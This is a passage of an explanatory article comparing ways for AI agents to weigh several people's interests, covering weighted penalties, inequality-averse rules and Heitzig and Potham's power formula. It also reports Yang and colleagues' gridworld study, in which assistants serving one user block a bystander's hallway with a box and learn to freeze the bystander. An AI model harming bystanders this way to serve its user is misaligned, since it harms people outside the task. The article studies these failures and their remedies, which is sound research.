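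γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · E[ Vᵢ(s′) ]

where E is the average over the value functions that person i might have.

Suppose the path round the garden is four steps longer, and ignore discounting. Going round lowers the agent's own reward by 4 and saves Alice 20, so it is worthwhile once her weight is above 0.2. The fence lowers the agent's reward by 50 and Bob's by 4, and saves Alice another 20, so the agent builds it once her weight is above 2.7.

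At a weight of 10, Alice's gain of 20 counts as 200, so Bob's weight would have to be above 37.5 to stop the fence. Without the weights, the fence leaves the three of them 34 worse off in total.

An agent using the losses-only version of the reward would not build this fence. Bob was going to cross the garden anyway, so the fence would improve on what Alice could expect at the start, and that version does not reward improvements.

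Turner's tea and coffee drinkers agreed on the weights for their shared agent, but Alice and Bob have no say in their weights. Alamdari and colleagues warn that separate coefficients could make an agent treat people unfairly as easily as fairly.

### Favouring whoever is worse off

Weights can also depend on how well people are doing instead of who they are. Under the *worst-off rule*, the agent's auxiliary reward is the expected value of the person whose expected value is lowest. This rule uses each person's average, unlike the worst-case rule, so a tiny chance of a disaster for Alice counts only in proportion to its probability.

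The *generalized Gini* rule is less extreme. It gives the largest weight to the person with the lowest expected value, the second largest to the person with the next lowest, and so on. In this invented example, a robot chooses where to leave a wheelbarrow that Alice, Bob and Carol share.

| Place | Value to Alice, Bob, Carol | Equal weights | Weights 3, 2, 1, lowest value first | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
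| Alice's gate | 12, 7, 1 | **20** | 29 | 1 |
| Shared yard | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | **32** | 4 |
| Crossroads | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 30 | **5** |

Each rule picks a different place. Moving the wheelbarrow from the yard to the crossroads lowers Alice's value by 3 and Bob's by 1, and raises Carol's by 1, which is an improvement only under the worst-off rule. If Carol's value were 1 wherever the wheelbarrow stood, the worst-off rule would score every place the same, but the Gini weights would still reward the robot for helping Alice and Bob.

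### Why the units matter

All three rules compare numbers that belong to different people. As with the owner of the drill, Alice's choices don't show the scale of her rewards. But the scale affects what the acting agent does, even if her weight stays at 1:

| Alice's estimated loss if someone crosses the garden | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|
| 2 | walks across the garden |
| 20 | walks round it |
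| 200 | builds the fence |

Multiplying Alice's rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying her caring coefficient by 10. Designers therefore can't assume that giving Alice and Bob each a coefficient of 1 treats them equally, unless they have some reason to think that one unit of reward matters as much to Alice as to Bob. Alamdari and colleagues call this kind of comparison a classic philosophical problem. Designers could try to adjust the coefficients to correct for different reward scales, but Alamdari and colleagues expect the right values to be hard to find.

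The worst-off rule also requires measuring everyone's values from the same zero point. Adding 100 to the value of every state for Alice doesn't change her choices or which outcome has the highest weighted sum. But it could keep Alice from ever counting as the worst-off person, however badly things go for her.

Voting avoids both problems, because a vote can use just each person's ranking of the outcomes. Alamdari and colleagues suggest voting for combining the values of people within a group. But rankings leave out how strongly people feel. If two walkers want a shortcut that saves each of them four steps, they can outvote Alice, who loses 20 each time.

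Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power puts everyone's goals on the same scale, because the value of each goal is a probability between 0 and 1. This rules out a *utility monster*, a person whose rewards are so large that an agent maximising the total would give them everything.

The drawback is that every listed goal now counts equally. Suppose Alice's goal is to have undamaged flowers this evening, and Bob's is to reach the exit within ten steps. If a fence raises her chance of success from 0 to 1 and lowers his from 1 to 0, the two changes are the same size, although Alice would have been very upset by damaged flowers and Bob is only slightly late.

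### Combining several people's power

Even with bounded values, it may be unclear which of two people has more power. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel. Each has an advantage the other lacks, so ranking them requires some further weighting. Heitzig and Potham's list of goals supplies one. It gives each person an effective number of achievable goals, X, and log₂ X is that person's power in bits. The robot's reward combines everybody's X:

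U = −( Σ X^−ξ )^η

The formula sums over people. The parameter ξ sets how strongly it favours those with less power, and η affects trade-offs between different times. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, so each person adds 1/X to the sum, and a smaller sum is better.

| Effective goals, X | Power in bits | Total bits | Sum of 1/X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |

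A robot that maximised total bits would be indifferent between these outcomes. With the combined formula, it prefers the equal split.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the same ranking from a set of conditions. One is that people whose power doesn't change should not affect which of two situations ranks higher. Another is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should count as an improvement, as long as the first still has at least as much afterward.

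The formula doesn't always produce equal shares. Suppose a robot has money for one bus fare out of town. If it splits the money equally between two people, neither can leave, so each has one option and the sum is 2. If it gives the whole fare to one of them, that person has two options and the sum falls to 1.5. Heitzig and Potham expect equal splits when power in bits grows in proportion to resources, and unequal splits when it grows much faster.

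### How well the formula protects a last choice

When ξ is 1, no gain for one other person can make up for leaving someone with only one option. If two people have at least two options each, the sum is at most 1. If one of them drops to a single option, that person alone adds 1, so the sum is above 1 however many options the other gains.

This protection disappears when enough other people benefit. Suppose one person has two options and ten others have four each, so the sum of the reciprocals is 3. If a robot reduces the first person to one option and gives the others six each, the sum falls to about 2.67, which the formula treats as an improvement.

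Heitzig and Potham prove that the last choice is safe against k beneficiaries who start with two options each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This covers one beneficiary when ξ is 1, but covering 1,000 would require ξ to be about 10, which makes the formula behave almost like the worst-off rule. They accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that each individual has some minimal rights.

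The formula also does not account for who has the power from one day to the next. Suppose two people share a car. Whoever has it on a given day can do four things, while the other can do only one. The sum is 1.25 every day, whether they take turns or one of them always has the car.

This happens because the robot combines people's power at each moment and then adds up the moments. Heitzig and Potham also describe the opposite order, which calculates each person's power over a lifetime before combining people. That version can favour taking turns, for example when ξ = 2 and η = 1. They chose the first order mostly for practical reasons, one being that it gives the robot a reward to learn from at each moment.

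### Assistants that help one person and block another

The need for such a rule is clearest when an assistant considers only its user. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies how such an assistant affects a bystander. It uses grids containing a user trapped in a corner, a bystander, and boxes that the assistant can move. The user and the bystander each earn a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, in some grids only after touching a key. They can share the goal square, so both can succeed.

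The assistant didn't know either person's goal. Yang and colleagues trained it with four different rewards: an estimate of the user's empowerment; the simpler proxy that Du's group had used; the number of states the user could reach; and the entropy of the user's future state. The two simulated people planned their own paths to the goal.

| What the assistant could do | What it did to the bystander |
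|---|---|
| push or pull boxes next to it | pushed a box into the hallway and left it there |
| only push boxes | reduced the bystander's empowerment about as much, while helping the user less |
| move any box without being in the grid | reduced the bystander's empowerment |
| move any box, or freeze the bystander for four steps | froze the bystander more often as training went on |

The bystander lost a statistically significant amount of empowerment in all four grids, with all four rewards. In the hallway, the loss was unnecessary because the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. Freezing the bystander may help the user because people in these grids can't walk through each other, so a moving bystander can get in the way.

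Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway grid by changing the positions of the key and the goal. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box across.

These were all variations on one map, with the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so 106 out of 110 doesn't indicate how often this harm would occur elsewhere. The researchers designed the map by hand and say that the effect requires a bottleneck. Homes and hospitals have many bottlenecks, such as narrow corridors, shared lifts and a single nurse on duty.

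### What it costs to include the bystander

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy called *joint empowerment*, which adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. The increase was fairly large (effect size 0.78 standard deviations). The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with the original assistant.

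The simple sum protected the bystander better than they had expected. They doubt it is a good objective for an assistant whose main job is to help its user, but they also suggest that accepting a lower reward for the user may be closer to what society wants.

Joint empowerment is a total in bits, so it rates giving one person four options and another person only one as no worse than giving each of them two. Heitzig and Potham's formula would rate the unequal split as worse, but nobody seems to have tested it with more than one person.

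A penalty on the bystander's losses might hinder the user less than joint empowerment does, because it would give the assistant a reason to keep the hallway open but no reason to spend time improving the bystander's position. In the original hallway grid, the user needn't have lost anything, since stepping aside was just as helpful. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a penalty. They propose combining empowerment with estimates of people's general goals or with social norms.

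Users may have their own reasons to want others included. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots. He thinks patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes life much easier for their caregivers.

### Who is on the list

Anyone the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, as Alice did when the agent walked across her garden. Including everyone is hard in practice because the assistant has to know what each person can do. Yang and colleagues expect this to be a serious obstacle to joint empowerment when there are many bystanders.

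The list also matters when people are born or die. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, each additional person increases the sum, and a larger sum is worse. Two people with two options each give a sum of 1, and a third person with two options raises it to 1.5. If the robot updated the list as the population changed, it would count a birth as a loss and a death as a gain.

If people stayed on the list after they died, counted as having only one option, a death would count as a loss. Treating possible children the same way would make each birth count as a gain, which would reward the robot for encouraging people to have more children. Heitzig and Potham's model avoids the question by using a fixed set of people. They warn that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause difficulties in very large settings.

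### Options to harm others

A penalty that simply counts options protects a burglar's ability to enter a house as much as the owner's ability to sleep there. It could instead give harmful options less weight. Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that gives a negative weight to a deer's option of eating the plants in a vegetable garden. The agent may then build a fence to keep the deer out.

Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to discourage such harm without any special weights, because harming someone reduces that person's power. They haven't analysed this formally, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose two neighbours have four options each, and a robot could give one of them a key to the other's house. The key would give its holder a fifth option, but using it for a burglary would leave the victim with only one option.

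If the robot keeps the key, the sum is 0.5. If it hands the key over and the probability of a burglary is p, the expected sum is 0.45 + 0.75p. When η is 1, the robot therefore hands over the key if p is below 1/15, or about 7%.

But in the 2025 version, the robot assumes that each person is equally likely to pursue any goal on the list, instead of forecasting this neighbour's actual goals. If burglary is one of ten listed goals, the robot gives it a 10% chance and keeps the key, but if it is one of 100, the robot gives it a 1% chance and hands the key over. The neighbour's character makes no difference unless the robot's model of habits and social norms includes it.

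The formula also counts some losses of power that many people would accept. A strike reduces what an employer can do, and a newspaper investigation may end a politician's career. A robot that withheld every option likely to reduce somebody else's power might refuse to help with either. To prevent this, the designer has to make a value judgement about which reductions are legitimate.

The garden example requires the same kind of judgement. If the land is private, Bob harms Alice by taking the shortcut, and a designer might reasonably give no weight to his ability to do so. If the path is a public right of way, Alice's fence is the harmful option.
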